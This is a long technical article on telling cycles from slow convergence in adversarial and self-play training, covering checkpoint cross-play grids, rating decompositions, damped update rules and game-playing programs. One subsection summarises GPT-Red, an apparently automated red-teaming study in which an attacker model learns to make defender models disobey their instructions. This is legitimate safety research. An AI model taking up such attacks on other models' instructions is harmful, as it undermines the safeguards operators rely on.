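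Such a run would look like a cycle on most of the tests, because the last iterate is exploitable, the time average converges, and play keeps returning to earlier strategies. Smaller steps only stretch the loops out. When Cai and colleagues tried step sizes that adapt during training, the loops were smaller but each took more steps. They conjecture that changing the step size won't fix the slow convergence in general. To diagnose the run correctly, an analyst would need to know that this rule has been proven to converge.

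Simulations of such games can also suffer from rounding error. With δ = 0.01, the probability of the main move came within e<sup>−50</sup> of 1, which rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Cai and colleagues used 1,000 digits of precision.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that the number of steps needed to converge can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. They also proved that no sharper analysis could remove this dependence. An engineer who suspects that the equilibrium includes a rarely used move should be slow to call a looping run a permanent cycle.

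Any general test also has a limit. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, can simulate any computer program in suitable matrix games. Determining whether learning will ever reach a given region can then be equivalent to determining whether a program will ever halt, which no algorithm can do in every case. Andrade and colleagues conclude that convergence to equilibrium is also undecidable in general. This doesn't rule out proofs of convergence for a particular game or for a whole class, such as two-player zero-sum games.

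### From pattern to diagnosis

| Pattern | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Loops shrink by a steady fraction per lap, and still shrink with smaller steps | Slow convergence |
| Loops keep their size, and the change per lap goes to zero as the steps get smaller | True cycle |
| Loops grow or persist at the current step size but shrink with smaller steps | Steps too large for a stable equilibrium |
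| Loops shrink in proportion when noise falls | Quasi-cycle sustained by noise |
| Distance between checkpoints grows with the square root of time, with no dips | Drift |
| Laps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic time axis, and the average stays exploitable | Lengthening cycle, once the learning-rate schedule has been ruled out |
| Exploitability falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic | Slow convergence at a power of t |
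| Returns continue after one side freezes | A schedule, a calendar effect or the learner's own training process |
| Movement stops but exploitability stays above zero | A resting point that isn't an equilibrium, such as static mode collapse |
| The last iterate is exploitable, the average is not, and the run covers only a few laps | Undecided between a cycle and slow convergence |

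## Playing saved checkpoints against each other

When two players compete, an engineer can also look for cycles by checking which versions beat which. The engineer saves both players at regular intervals, plays every saved version of one against every saved version of the other, and plots the scores as a shaded grid.

An ordinary training curve shows only the diagonal of this grid, where both players come from the same moment. Bader-Natal and Pollack point out in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that two cells are comparable only if they share a player. Results can therefore be compared along a row or a column, but not along the diagonal.

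Suppose someone saves Ann and Ben each time Ann has just switched moves. Over two laps, Ann's results would be:

| | Ben 1 (paper) | Ben 2 (rock) | Ben 3 (scissors) | Ben 4 (paper) | Ben 5 (rock) | Ben 6 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 1 (scissors) | win | loss | draw | win | loss | draw |
| Ann 2 (paper) | draw | win | loss | draw | win | loss |
| Ann 3 (rock) | loss | draw | win | loss | draw | win |
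| Ann 4 (scissors) | win | loss | draw | win | loss | draw |
| Ann 5 (paper) | draw | win | loss | draw | win | loss |
| Ann 6 (rock) | loss | draw | win | loss | draw | win |

Ann wins every game on the diagonal, so the training curve would be flat at 100%. If the saves came just after Ben's switches, the curve would be flat at zero. The cycle is visible in the other cells. Each version of Ann beats the Ben saved at the same time, draws with the Ben from one save earlier, loses to the Ben from two saves earlier, and beats the Ben from three saves earlier. The result depends only on how much earlier or later Ben's version is than Ann's, so equal results line up in diagonal bands.

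### Bands in theory, patchworks in practice

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced such grids in 1995 for simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other. They played the best individual of each generation against the best opponent from that generation and every earlier one, which fills half the grid. They called this a "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" plot. Steady progress should make the shading change smoothly, because individuals should beat older opponents by more. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano later filled in the other half with games against opponents from later generations.

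Published plots rarely matched these predictions. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 plots in the literature. Eight showed progress, four were nearly uniform and showed no progress, and ten were irregular patchworks of rectangles, which they called "tartan". None of the 22 had regular bands.

A patchwork appears when players keep the same strategy for a while and then change abruptly. If both populations play rock from generation 50, the first switches to paper at generation 55 and the second to scissors at generation 60, the grid contains a rectangle of draws five generations by ten. Some researchers had taken patchworks as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this with the three rock-paper-scissors experiments described earlier:

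| Experiment | Actual behaviour | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Players defined by three probabilities | regular cycle | diagonal bands |
| Players that are small decision programs | irregular cycle | patchwork |
| The same programs with selection turned off | random drift | patchwork |

A patchwork is therefore consistent with both irregular cycling and drift. Blurring the grids and tracing the boundaries between light and dark made the bands in the first experiment much clearer, but the other two grids remained hard to interpret. The processed grid for the irregular cycle had one diagonal band near the edge that did not appear in the grid for drift, though it could have been an artifact of the edge itself.

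Three other kinds of plot helped to tell the cases apart:

- An event plot marked every generation in which the first population's best player chose paper, or the second's chose rock, more than 66% of the time. The marks came in a fixed order with a period of about 40 generations in the regular cycle, in a mostly consistent order in the irregular one, and in no clear order under drift.
- A strategy plot showed how often each population's best and average players chose each move. For the decision programs, the researchers calculated this by running each program against every possible sequence of opponent moves.
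- A plot of the mean and variance of scores showed when selection had stopped working. Around generations 44 to 49 of the irregular cycle, nearly everyone in one population was losing to everyone in the other, so selection had no differences to act on.

The last plot also helps explain why the cycle was irregular. At generation 23, the first population's best player chose rock and the second's chose paper. The first population took until generation 37 to find scissors because it had to wait for a lucky mutation. Cartlidge and Bullock argue that irregular cycles should be normal wherever learners have to rediscover a strategy each time. By contrast, in a simulation of three bacterial strains that displace one another in a cycle, all three strains were always present, and the grid showed fairly regular bands.

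Each experiment is represented by one run, and the researchers compared the grids by eye. Their results therefore show that people can't reliably tell the two patchworks apart by looking, though a statistical test might. To make the event plots, the researchers also had to know in advance which strategies mattered, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors but hard in a game with millions of possible strategies.

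Even a perfectly regular cycle can produce rectangles in the grid. In the game f = xy, each cell is one saved x multiplied by one saved y. When the learners circle the equilibrium, x and y each change sign every half lap, so the grid is a checkerboard of squares half a lap wide. The sign of a cycle would be the even spacing of these squares rather than a diagonal band.

This ambiguity affects how far we can rely on older evidence. Simione and Nolfi (2019) write that the most common outcome of competitive evolution experiments is a cycle in which populations abandon and rediscover similar strategies. They cite three studies for this, including a 1998 paper by Nolfi and Floreano that Cartlidge and Bullock list among those that treated patchworks as support for cycling.

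### Finding the moment an ability disappears

Individual cells can be informative even when the overall pattern isn't. If a player beats an opponent and a later version of that player loses to the same opponent, the player has lost an ability. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used such reversals to trace what went wrong in particular runs. They evolved two populations of simulated creatures that fought for control of a cube, and scored every creature only against the other population's current champion. Each run lasted 500 generations, and they played roughly every tenth champion from each side against every tenth from the other.

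In one run, the second population's eleventh sampled champion could beat every sampled champion from the first population, including later ones. Its population still replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The first population then found a way to beat this more specialised creature and took the lead. In a second run, a new kind of champion in the first population changed the ranking in the second. The creature that did least badly against the newcomer became champion, although it lost to many opponents that its predecessors could beat.

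Neither episode is a cycle, because the grid shows only that an ability disappeared. In a cycle, the ability would return and then disappear again. The same caution applies to the ups and downs in the difficulty of R-Zero's questions, discussed earlier.

### Better against which opponents?

A claim that later checkpoints are better depends on the opponents used to compare them. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, distinguishes three kinds of progress:

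- **Local progress:** new players do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
- **Historical progress:** they do better against all the opponents the run has produced so far.
- **Global progress:** they do better against all possible opponents.

Every switch in Ann and Ben's game is local progress, but no lap improves on the one before, so there is no lasting historical progress. A grid of games between checkpoints from one run can reveal this. It can't establish global progress, because the players trained against the opponents in the grid. Miconi compares using these opponents to testing a classifier on its own training data. Playing every checkpoint against every opposing checkpoint, including later ones, helps only a little, since the later opponents descend from the earlier ones.

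The remedy is to bring in opponents from independent runs. Miconi and Channon took two runs with two populations each and played 50 sampled champions from each population against the 150 from the other three. Several champions of one population had beaten every opponent in their own run. Two of them also beat almost all of the 150, but others did much worse. Another population had some champions with perfect records in their own run, while its counterpart in the other run had none. The wider set of opponents showed that the population with the perfect records was clearly weaker than its counterpart, which neither run's own grid could have shown.

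The two kinds of progress can conflict. Miconi cites experiments by Nolfi and Floreano in which simulated predators and prey also faced past champions during training. They became better at beating their ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to players that had trained without past champions. Sevan Ficici proved that if players are ranked by average score, perfect historical progress can temporarily lead away from the best strategy overall.

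Opponents from other runs are still a sample of possible opponents. If every run uses the same network and training method, the runs may all miss the same strategies. Doubling the number of runs also roughly quadruples the number of games.

### What a single rating hides

Developers often reduce a grid to one number per checkpoint. The simplest is a count of wins, but this can mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives an example in which A beats 499 of 500 opponents and B beats 498, so the count ranks A higher even if B beats A.

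That paper instead uses the dominance tournament. The first generation's champion starts a list, and each later champion joins only if it beats every champion already on the list. This takes far fewer games than a full grid. In a pure cycle, the list soon stops growing. If rock comes first, paper joins by beating rock, but scissors loses to rock and can't join. The list also stops growing when training has converged or stalled, so a short list doesn't show that training is cycling.

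Ratings such as Elo have a similar weakness. The Bradley–Terry model, which *ShuttleArena* uses for simulated badminton, gives player i a rating ρ<sub>i</sub> and predicts that i beats j with probability

e<sup>ρ<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>ρ<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>ρ<sub>j</sub></sup>).

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half its games overall. The best-fitting ratings are then equal, and the rating model predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points. More games wouldn't help, because no set of ratings can represent a cycle.

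The split into transitive and cyclic parts that Balduzzi and colleagues used recovers what the ratings miss. For a grid in which all players meet one another, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract 50 from every win percentage, and enter 0 for each player against itself.
2. Average each player's row to get its rating.
3. For each pair, subtract the second player's rating from the first's. This difference is the transitive part of the result, and whatever remains is the cyclic part.

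In the 70% example, A's row is 0, +20 and −20, which averages 0. The other two rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so all three ratings are 0. The transitive part is therefore zero, and the cyclic part is the entire grid.

Real runs are more likely to combine the two. Suppose a late checkpoint beats a middle one 80% of the time, the middle one beats an early one 80% of the time, and the early one beats the late one 60% of the time. The ratings are then +6.7 for the late checkpoint, 0 for the middle one and −6.7 for the early one.

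| Pair | Result minus 50 | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late against middle | +30 | +6.7 | +23.3 |
| Middle against early | +30 | +6.7 | +23.3 |
| Late against early | −10 | +13.3 | −23.3 |

A plot of these ratings would show steady improvement, even though the newest checkpoint usually loses to the oldest. The cyclic part accounts for 86% of the grid's squared size.

A cyclic part shows that some checkpoints beat one another in a circle, but it doesn't prove that training is cycling, because the learner may have passed through each style only once. Noise also produces a cyclic part. Thirty checkpoints form 435 pairs, but their ratings contain only 29 independent numbers, so about 93% of the random error in the grid ends up in the cyclic part. To test whether a cyclic part is more than noise, an analyst can simulate many grids from the ratings alone, with the same number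 of games per pair, and check whether the real grid's cyclic part is larger than theirs.

### How many games it takes

With about 385 games per pair, the 95% margin of error near a 50% win rate is 5 percentage points either way, so an observed win rate of 55% is just enough to tell a pair from an even contest. A checkpoint whose true win rate is 55% would still fall short of that threshold about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes about 783 games. Playing all 435 pairs of 30 checkpoints takes about 167,000 games at 385 per pair, or about 341,000 at 783 per pair. Bigger differences need far fewer games, and about 25 per pair are enough for a margin of 20 points.

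Testing hundreds of cells also produces false positives. If all 30 checkpoints were equally good, about 22 of the 435 pairs would still appear to differ at the 95% level, so a pattern across many cells is better evidence than any single surprising result.

Averaging the newer player's win rate over all pairs of checkpoints the same number of saves apart can make a regular cycle easier to detect. Among 30 checkpoints, 25 pairs are five saves apart. With 200 games per pair, the average for that gap has a margin of error of 1.4 points. If the average falls below 50% at some gap and recovers at a longer one, the run is probably cycling. The method works less well for irregular cycles, because the wins and losses at a given gap tend to cancel out.

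Saving fewer checkpoints reduces computation more. Miconi and Channon sampled every tenth champion, which cut the number of games by a factor of 100. They argue that this loses only short-term detail and makes the grid easier to read. But the interval has to be much shorter than one cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock's regular cycle took about 40 generations, so saving every tenth generation would capture four points per cycle. Saving every fortieth would capture the same point each time, and the run would look as if it had settled.

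When training uses whole populations, the experimenter must also choose which members to save. Bader-Natal and Pollack argue that saving only each generation's best member gives little information about the rest of the population, and that the choice of "best" can change the result. By their formulas, 256 generations with 20 players on each side would need about 76,000 evaluations if only the best members were saved and 26 million if everyone were.

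They also warn that averaging each generation's results tends to hide cycles. Their measure compares the newest population with the oldest one in a fixed-length memory by testing both against every saved opponent. The length of the memory can change the result drastically. For example, if it matched one lap of the cycle, the newest and oldest populations would be nearly the same, and the measure would show no change.

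### Patches in a badminton grid

The *ShuttleArena* study tested checkpoints from one training run against 30 opponents saved every 200,000 steps, up to 6 million. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but the grid of results also had patches away from the diagonal, which the paper describes as "possible non-transitivity".

It is fair to call the cycle "possible". With a margin of error of about 7 points per cell, one or two of the 30 results in each row would fall outside it by chance. The training method also changed halfway through, at 3 million steps, from mostly facing the learner with recent versions of itself to using a wider range of past versions. The grid has a visible boundary near that point, which the paper links to the change, so at least one block edge probably came from the training schedule rather than from a cycle.

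The paper also fitted ratings to runs from five random seeds. With only recent opponents, ratings levelled off at around 3 million steps, while with the wider range they kept rising until 5 or 6 million. This is better evidence that the wider range helped than the single grid was. But it can't show whether the early plateau was a cycle, because ratings would level off whether the learner had stopped changing or was cycling through a fixed set of styles.

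### GPT-Red's dips in attack success

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a grid helps explain a curve that looks like cycling. OpenAI trained one language model to get other models to disobey their instructions, while training those models to resist. To study how the two sides affect each other, the researchers ran smaller experiments with one attacker and one defender on a single family of tasks.

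The attacker's success rate against its current defender dipped repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues attribute the dips to the defender learning to resist one approach, after which the attacker moved on to another. The success rate alone doesn't establish this, because it covers only the diagonal of the grid and would also dip and recover if the attacker were rotating through a few old approaches that the defender kept forgetting how to resist.

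The researchers therefore tested saved attackers against both earlier and later versions of the defender. Against each version, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones. If the attacker had been cycling, its success against any fixed defender should have risen and fallen as it returned to earlier behaviour. The defender also improved roughly steadily on held-out tests. These results suggest that the dips were part of an arms race in which both sides kept improving, at least during these runs.

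The evidence is limited because OpenAI trained both models and chose the tasks, the checkpoints and the comparisons to publish. The saved defenders also came from the same run as the attackers, so the grid measures progress only within that run. This progress may not hold against other defenders, since attackers that the researchers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others. Playing the saved attackers against defenders from independent runs would show how much of their improvement carries over.

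## Interventions on the update rule

In f(x, y) = xy, each learner updates based on the other's current position while the other is also moving, so the two rotate around the equilibrium. Several changes to the update rule can damp this rotation without changing the opponent or the data. Earlier sections covered gradient penalties and partial retraining steps. The table shows what other methods do in the undamped game after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, with distances from equilibrium given as multiples of the starting distance.

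| Update | Gradients per learner per step | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simultaneous steps | 1 | 145 |
| The same, with the first learner's step cut to 0.01 | 1 | spiral about 1.6 times as large |
| Time average of alternating steps | 1 | at most 0.02 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 0.006 |
| Pull of strength 0.1 towards the starting point | 1 | 0.10 |
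| The same, with the reference point moved once, at step 500 | 1 | 0.02 |

### Averaging the path

Averaging leaves training alone and changes only what the developer keeps from it. It works in zero-sum games because of a link between exploitability and regret, a learner's shortfall against the best fixed strategy. When the two players' regrets are added together, their actual earnings cancel. What remains is the total each could have earned by replying to the other's whole record, so after T rounds

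exploitability of the time averages = (regret of player 1 + regret of player 2) / T.

In a zero-sum game, if each player's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium. Shapley's game isn't zero-sum, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

The usual guarantee for gradient descent is that regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, and it needs steps of about 1/√T. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in ring-shaped versions of rock-paper-scissors, gradient descent achieves the same rate with a constant step if the step is large enough and both players start at the same point. This holds for almost all such starting points. The players keep cycling, and the proof uses the regularity of the cycle to bound regret.

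For f = xy, averaging the iterates works only if the path stays bounded. Each step changes x by −ηy, so the average of y over T steps is the net change in x divided by −ηT. Alternating steps keep that change small, and the average approaches equilibrium. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 spiral out so fast that after 1,000 steps the average is 1.4 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point.

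As noted earlier, averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't average their strategies. Suppose a one-weight network plays heads with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>). It plays heads 99.8% of the time with w = 6 and 12% of the time with w = −2. Choosing between the two networks at random gives 56% heads, but the average weight, w = 2, gives 88%. In matching pennies, an opponent could win an average of 0.12 per round against the mixture and 0.76 against the averaged network.

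Drawing a checkpoint at random for each game plays the true average, but requires storing every checkpoint. Most developers who average instead keep a single moving average of the weights, which needs only one extra copy of the network. At each step, the new average is τ times the old average plus 1 − τ times the current weights.

The alternating path in f = xy completes a cycle in 63 steps, and a moving average of it with τ = 0.999 circles at about 1% of the original radius. If a cycle took 6,283 steps, the average would circle at 71% of that radius. A moving average therefore suppresses only cycles much shorter than its memory, which is about 1,000 steps here.

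Yazıcı and co-authors studied this method for GANs in 2018. They proved that in simple games like xy, the averaged weights still circle, but the circle shrinks to nothing as τ approaches 1. They also reported better image scores for several GAN designs and datasets. The improvement probably comes from smoothing small, fast oscillations. There is no general reason to expect that averaging the weights of a generator that makes 3s and one that makes 7s would give a generator that makes both.

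Moving averages also help in self-play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game and compared averaged weights with current weights in three large runs. The average was weaker for the first few thousand iterations because it still contained early, poor weights. From iteration 4,000 onward it was stronger at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, enough to win about 59% of games. At iteration 39,000 it still led by 32 points, enough to win about 55%. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains replies to opponents that training no longer produces, but averaging also smooths out abrupt updates, and they didn't separate the two effects.

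### Extragradient and optimistic steps

Extragradient changes the path itself. Each learner takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial position, and then goes back and takes the real step using that second gradient. In f = xy the trial positions are x − ηy and y + ηx, so the real updates are

x′ = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y′ = y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

The −η² terms pull both learners towards zero. Squaring and adding gives a squared distance multiplied by

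(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

At η = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so the radius shrinks by about 0.5% per step and halves in about 139 steps, a little over two laps. Plain simultaneous steps of the same size make the radius grow by 0.5% per step.

The radius shrinks for any step size η below 1. It shrinks fastest at about η = 0.71, where it halves in fewer than five steps. At η = 0.01, halving takes about 13,900 steps, the same as in the slow spiral used earlier to test diagnostics. An engineer who responds to oscillation by cutting the step size could therefore slow a quickly converging run so much that it looks like a cycle.

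Extragradient's main cost is a second gradient evaluation per step. Optimistic gradient avoids it by assuming that the latest change in the gradient will repeat:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − 2ηy<sub>t</sub> + ηy<sub>t−1</sub>

y<sub>t+1</sub> = y<sub>t</sub> + 2ηx<sub>t</sub> − ηx<sub>t−1</sub>.

At η = 0.1 the method halves the radius in about 137 steps, with half the gradient evaluations of extragradient. It has to store the previous gradient and can't take steps as large as extragradient can, since it diverges here once η exceeds about 0.58.

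Both methods provably converge in zero-sum games where each player's loss is convex in its own parameters, but the proofs assume exact gradients. If each gradient measurement in f = xy has an independent random error with standard deviation s, extragradient learners keep moving at a typical distance of about 1.4s from equilibrium, however small the step size. Smaller steps add less noise but weaken the damping in the same proportion. Training on minibatches produces this kind of noise, so a GAN trained with extragradient may keep circling.

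As an earlier section described, optimistic multiplicative weights can also take extremely long to converge when an equilibrium contains a rarely used move. Outside zero-sum games, convergence is not guaranteed in general. Toonsi and Shamma allow learning rules to have extra internal variables, such as the stored gradient, and show that some mixed equilibria can be learned only if the part of the rule that processes those variables is unstable.

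### Different speeds for the two learners

Giving the learners different step sizes does nothing to damp f = xy. In continuous time the circle becomes an ellipse, and with simultaneous steps the spiral still grows, by a factor of √(1 + η<sub>x</sub>η<sub>y</sub>) per step. Speeds matter once one learner has some damping of its own, as a GAN's discriminator does with a gradient penalty. Take

f(x, y) = xy − (μ/2)y²,

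where only the second learner pays for straying from zero. While the learners are spiralling, each simultaneous step multiplies the square of the spiral's size by

1 − η<sub>y</sub>(μ − η<sub>x</sub>).

The spiral shrinks only if the first learner, which is undamped, has a step size smaller than μ. With μ = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.1, the spiral grows. Cutting only the first learner's step size to 0.01 makes the spiral halve about every 350 steps, compared with about every 3,500 if both are cut to 0.01. It is therefore better to slow down only the undamped learner.

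Heusel and co-authors applied this idea to GANs in 2017, using separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator, and reported better image scores than with a single rate. Their convergence proof assumes that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed. That assumption fails for f = xy, where the second learner keeps moving in one direction for any fixed nonzero x. The developer also has to tune the ratio between the two rates, and the slower network may need more steps to learn.

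### Pulling towards a reference strategy

A penalty for moving away from a reference strategy adds damping directly. Suppose the reference in f = xy is the point (a, b):

f(x, y) = xy + (μ/2)(x − a)² − (μ/2)(y − b)².

The learners now spiral inward if their steps are small enough, but they settle away from the true equilibrium unless the reference is already there. Their resting point is μ/√(1 + μ²) times as far from the true equilibrium as the reference is, or about 10% of that distance when μ = 0.1 and about 71% when μ = 1.

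Moving the reference removes this bias. If the developer lets the learners settle and then makes their resting point the new reference, the error shrinks by the same factor again. With μ = 0.1, three rounds cut the error to about a thousandth. A stronger pull makes the learners settle sooner but reduces the error less in each round. This procedure is called the proximal point method, and an extragradient step approximates one of its rounds with two gradients.

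Extragradient was faster in the table, but an explicit pull works better under noise because its strength doesn't depend on the step size. With μ = 0.1 and the same measurement error s as before, the learners typically stay about 0.3s from their resting point at η = 0.01 and about 0.1s at η = 0.001.

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat et al., 2020) develops this approach for games with hidden information. It extends the recurrence theorem to such games under a further condition, and shows that changing the rewards makes play converge to a slightly modified equilibrium. It also shows how to recover the original equilibrium if that equilibrium uses every move.

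DeepMind used the method in DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, in which players can't see the types of each other's pieces. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes a three-step loop in which DeepNash adds a penalty for departing from a reference strategy, learns an approximate solution to the modified game, and uses that solution as the next reference.

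Magnetic mirror descent puts the pull into the update instead of the rewards. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...* At each decision, the new strategy π is the one that maximizes

E<sub>π</sub>[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π<sub>t</sub>).

Here q(a) is the estimated value of move a, ρ is the reference or "magnet", and π<sub>t</sub> is the current strategy. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The α term pulls play towards the magnet, and the 1/η term limits the size of each update.

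With a fixed magnet, the resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better moves but still sometimes play worse ones. Each move's probability is proportional to its probability under the magnet times e<sup>q/α</sup>. With a uniform magnet and α = 0.2, a move worth 1 point less than another is played 1/148 as often. If the resulting strategy becomes the new magnet and the values stay the same, the ratio falls to about 1/22,000.

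The 2022 paper proved that magnetic mirror descent converges to a quantal response equilibrium at an exponential rate. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses the method with a fixed uniform magnet, notes that exploitability levels off above zero, except in rock-paper-scissors, where the uniform magnet is already the equilibrium. Developers often weaken the pull during training, although *NashDreamer* reports that no convergence proof is known for a weakening pull or a moving magnet.

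### A comparison by exact exploitability

Standard policy gradient algorithms such as PPO already limit the size of each update and reward randomness, which acts much like a pull towards the uniform strategy. Researchers nonetheless long assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play would fail in games with hidden information, and built more elaborate methods based on fictitious play and other game-solving algorithms. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that the ordinary methods had simply been tuned badly.

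To test this, the researchers wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability for five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of decision situations, but a calculation takes less than two minutes. They compared three policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four others. NFSP is based on fictitious play, PSRO on best responses to a growing population, and ESCHER on regret minimization. R-NaD is DeepNash's algorithm, which uses a moving reference.

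Each method was tested with 50 random settings per game, with three runs of 10 million steps per setting. The five best settings for each method and game were then run ten more times, bringing the overall total to 7,000 runs. The policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four methods outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases, while ESCHER was never competitive.

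The exact measurement makes this much stronger evidence than a table of win rates, which non-transitive play can distort. The fresh runs also prevent lucky tuning runs from determining the result. But four of the five games are similar, the comparison included only one algorithm from each older family, and preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The team had also predicted the outcome before tuning the competing methods. Sokota co-wrote both this comparison and the paper that introduced magnetic mirror descent. The researchers published every run and say they haven't established that their hypothesis is true.

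R-NaD's results suggest that bias from a fixed reference wasn't the main problem at this training length. A method with a moving reference might do better in longer runs, once the fixed-reference methods approach the lowest exploitability their bias allows.

### Stratego for a few thousand dollars

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to Stratego. Its program, Ataraxos, won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

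Ataraxos starts training with a strong pull towards random play and large updates, and weakens both over time. The damped version of f = xy shows why they should shrink together. Simultaneous steps converge only if the step size η is below 2μ/(1 + μ²), where μ is the strength of the pull, so weakening the pull without cutting η would eventually restart the outward spiral. Keeping the pull strong would leave the bias in place. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening it too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Weakening it too fast brought quick gains, but then play became too predictable, which stopped further learning and often made the program easy to exploit.

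| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Games at a Stratego world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The cost figure for DeepNash is based partly on one developer's recollection of how long training took. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works.

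Several things besides damping contributed to the result. Ataraxos had a very fast simulator, trained only on the most informative moves, and searched ahead during play. The search added about 120 Elo points. Tests with three random seeds showed that weakening the pull and reducing the learning rate both mattered. Those tests measured strength against one fixed opponent, because nobody can calculate exact exploitability for a game as large as Stratego. They show that the schedule improved play, but they don't directly show that it prevented a cycle.

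It is unclear how carefully such schedules need tuning. Straka and colleagues tried three pairs of schedules for the learning rate and the randomness bonus, with one run each, and all three reached similar strength. They suspect that the range matters more than the exact shape of the decline. Training was also stable without the explicit KL limit on update size, although PPO limits updates in another way. Their program beat the strongest human player 189 games to 67.

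### Language models trained on pairwise preferences

The same methods apply when developers train a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In the earlier example of three people ranking answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A model that always answers A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with a model that always answers C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time loses no more than half its comparisons on average against any rival. That mixture is the equilibrium of the preference game, and plain self-play might circle around it.

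Developers need the last iterate to converge because they want to release one model rather than a collection of checkpoints. They also usually regularise towards the original model so that training doesn't ruin its other abilities. The target is then the equilibrium of the regularised game, and the bias this introduces is partly intentional.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies extragradient to this regularised game. It proves that the last iterate's error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, with no need to solve a separate optimisation problem each time, and reports better results than existing methods. The proof assumes each possible answer has its own adjustable number, but a real language model shares its weights across answers, so changing one answer's probability also changes others. Each update also takes two training iterations, as in the toy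 game.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the problem of shared weights more directly by analysing policies with a more realistic set of parameters. It proves that simple self-play converges in the last iterate with high probability, but also identifies a possible limit on its stability. Adding a proximal point step, which pulls each round towards a recent version of the model, stabilizes the method. The convergence proof covers this combined method, and a more practical version, Nash Prox, did well when used to train language models.

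In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), Huang and colleagues change the game during training by starting mainly with the transitive part of their preference score and gradually adding the cyclic part. This is meant to make the model reasonably good before it faces preferences that could make it cycle. With a small preference model, the method reached a 44.75% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and beat earlier self-play methods.

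Such benchmark scores are weak evidence about cycling. A model can improve against a fixed rival while remaining exploitable, and if human preferences are mostly transitive, plain self-play may never have cycled much. A more direct test would be to train a new model to beat the final one in comparisons and measure how often it wins.

### When the motion stops in the wrong place

A learner can stop moving without reaching an equilibrium. In games such as f = xy or rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, a point where neither player can gain by a small change is always an equilibrium. Neural networks don't give that assurance, because payoffs aren't linear in their weights. Consider

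f(x, y) = xy − x²/4 − y²/2.

With plain simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the learners spiral into the origin, halving their distance from it about every 30 steps. But when y = 0, f equals −x²/4, so x = 0 is the worst choice for the first learner, which is trying to minimize f. The second learner's reactions keep x there, because whenever x moves, y follows and pushes x back.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. If the second learner always responds, its best reply is y = x, which makes f equal to x²/4, so the first learner's best choice is x = 0. A developer who only wants a generator that does well against a well-trained discriminator might accept such a point. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the first learner would do better elsewhere if the second were frozen.

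Mazumdar and colleagues show that gradient learners can also almost surely avoid a genuine equilibrium in some games that aren't zero-sum, even when the gradients are exact and only the starting point is random. In simulated linear-quadratic games, a standard test for learning with several agents, policy gradient methods avoided the equilibrium in many cases, and trying more random starting points wouldn't help in those cases.

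Hsieh and co-authors showed that a broad class of methods, including extragradient, can also be drawn to loops that contain no resting point at all. This can happen in a game with just two numbers:

f(x, y) = xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

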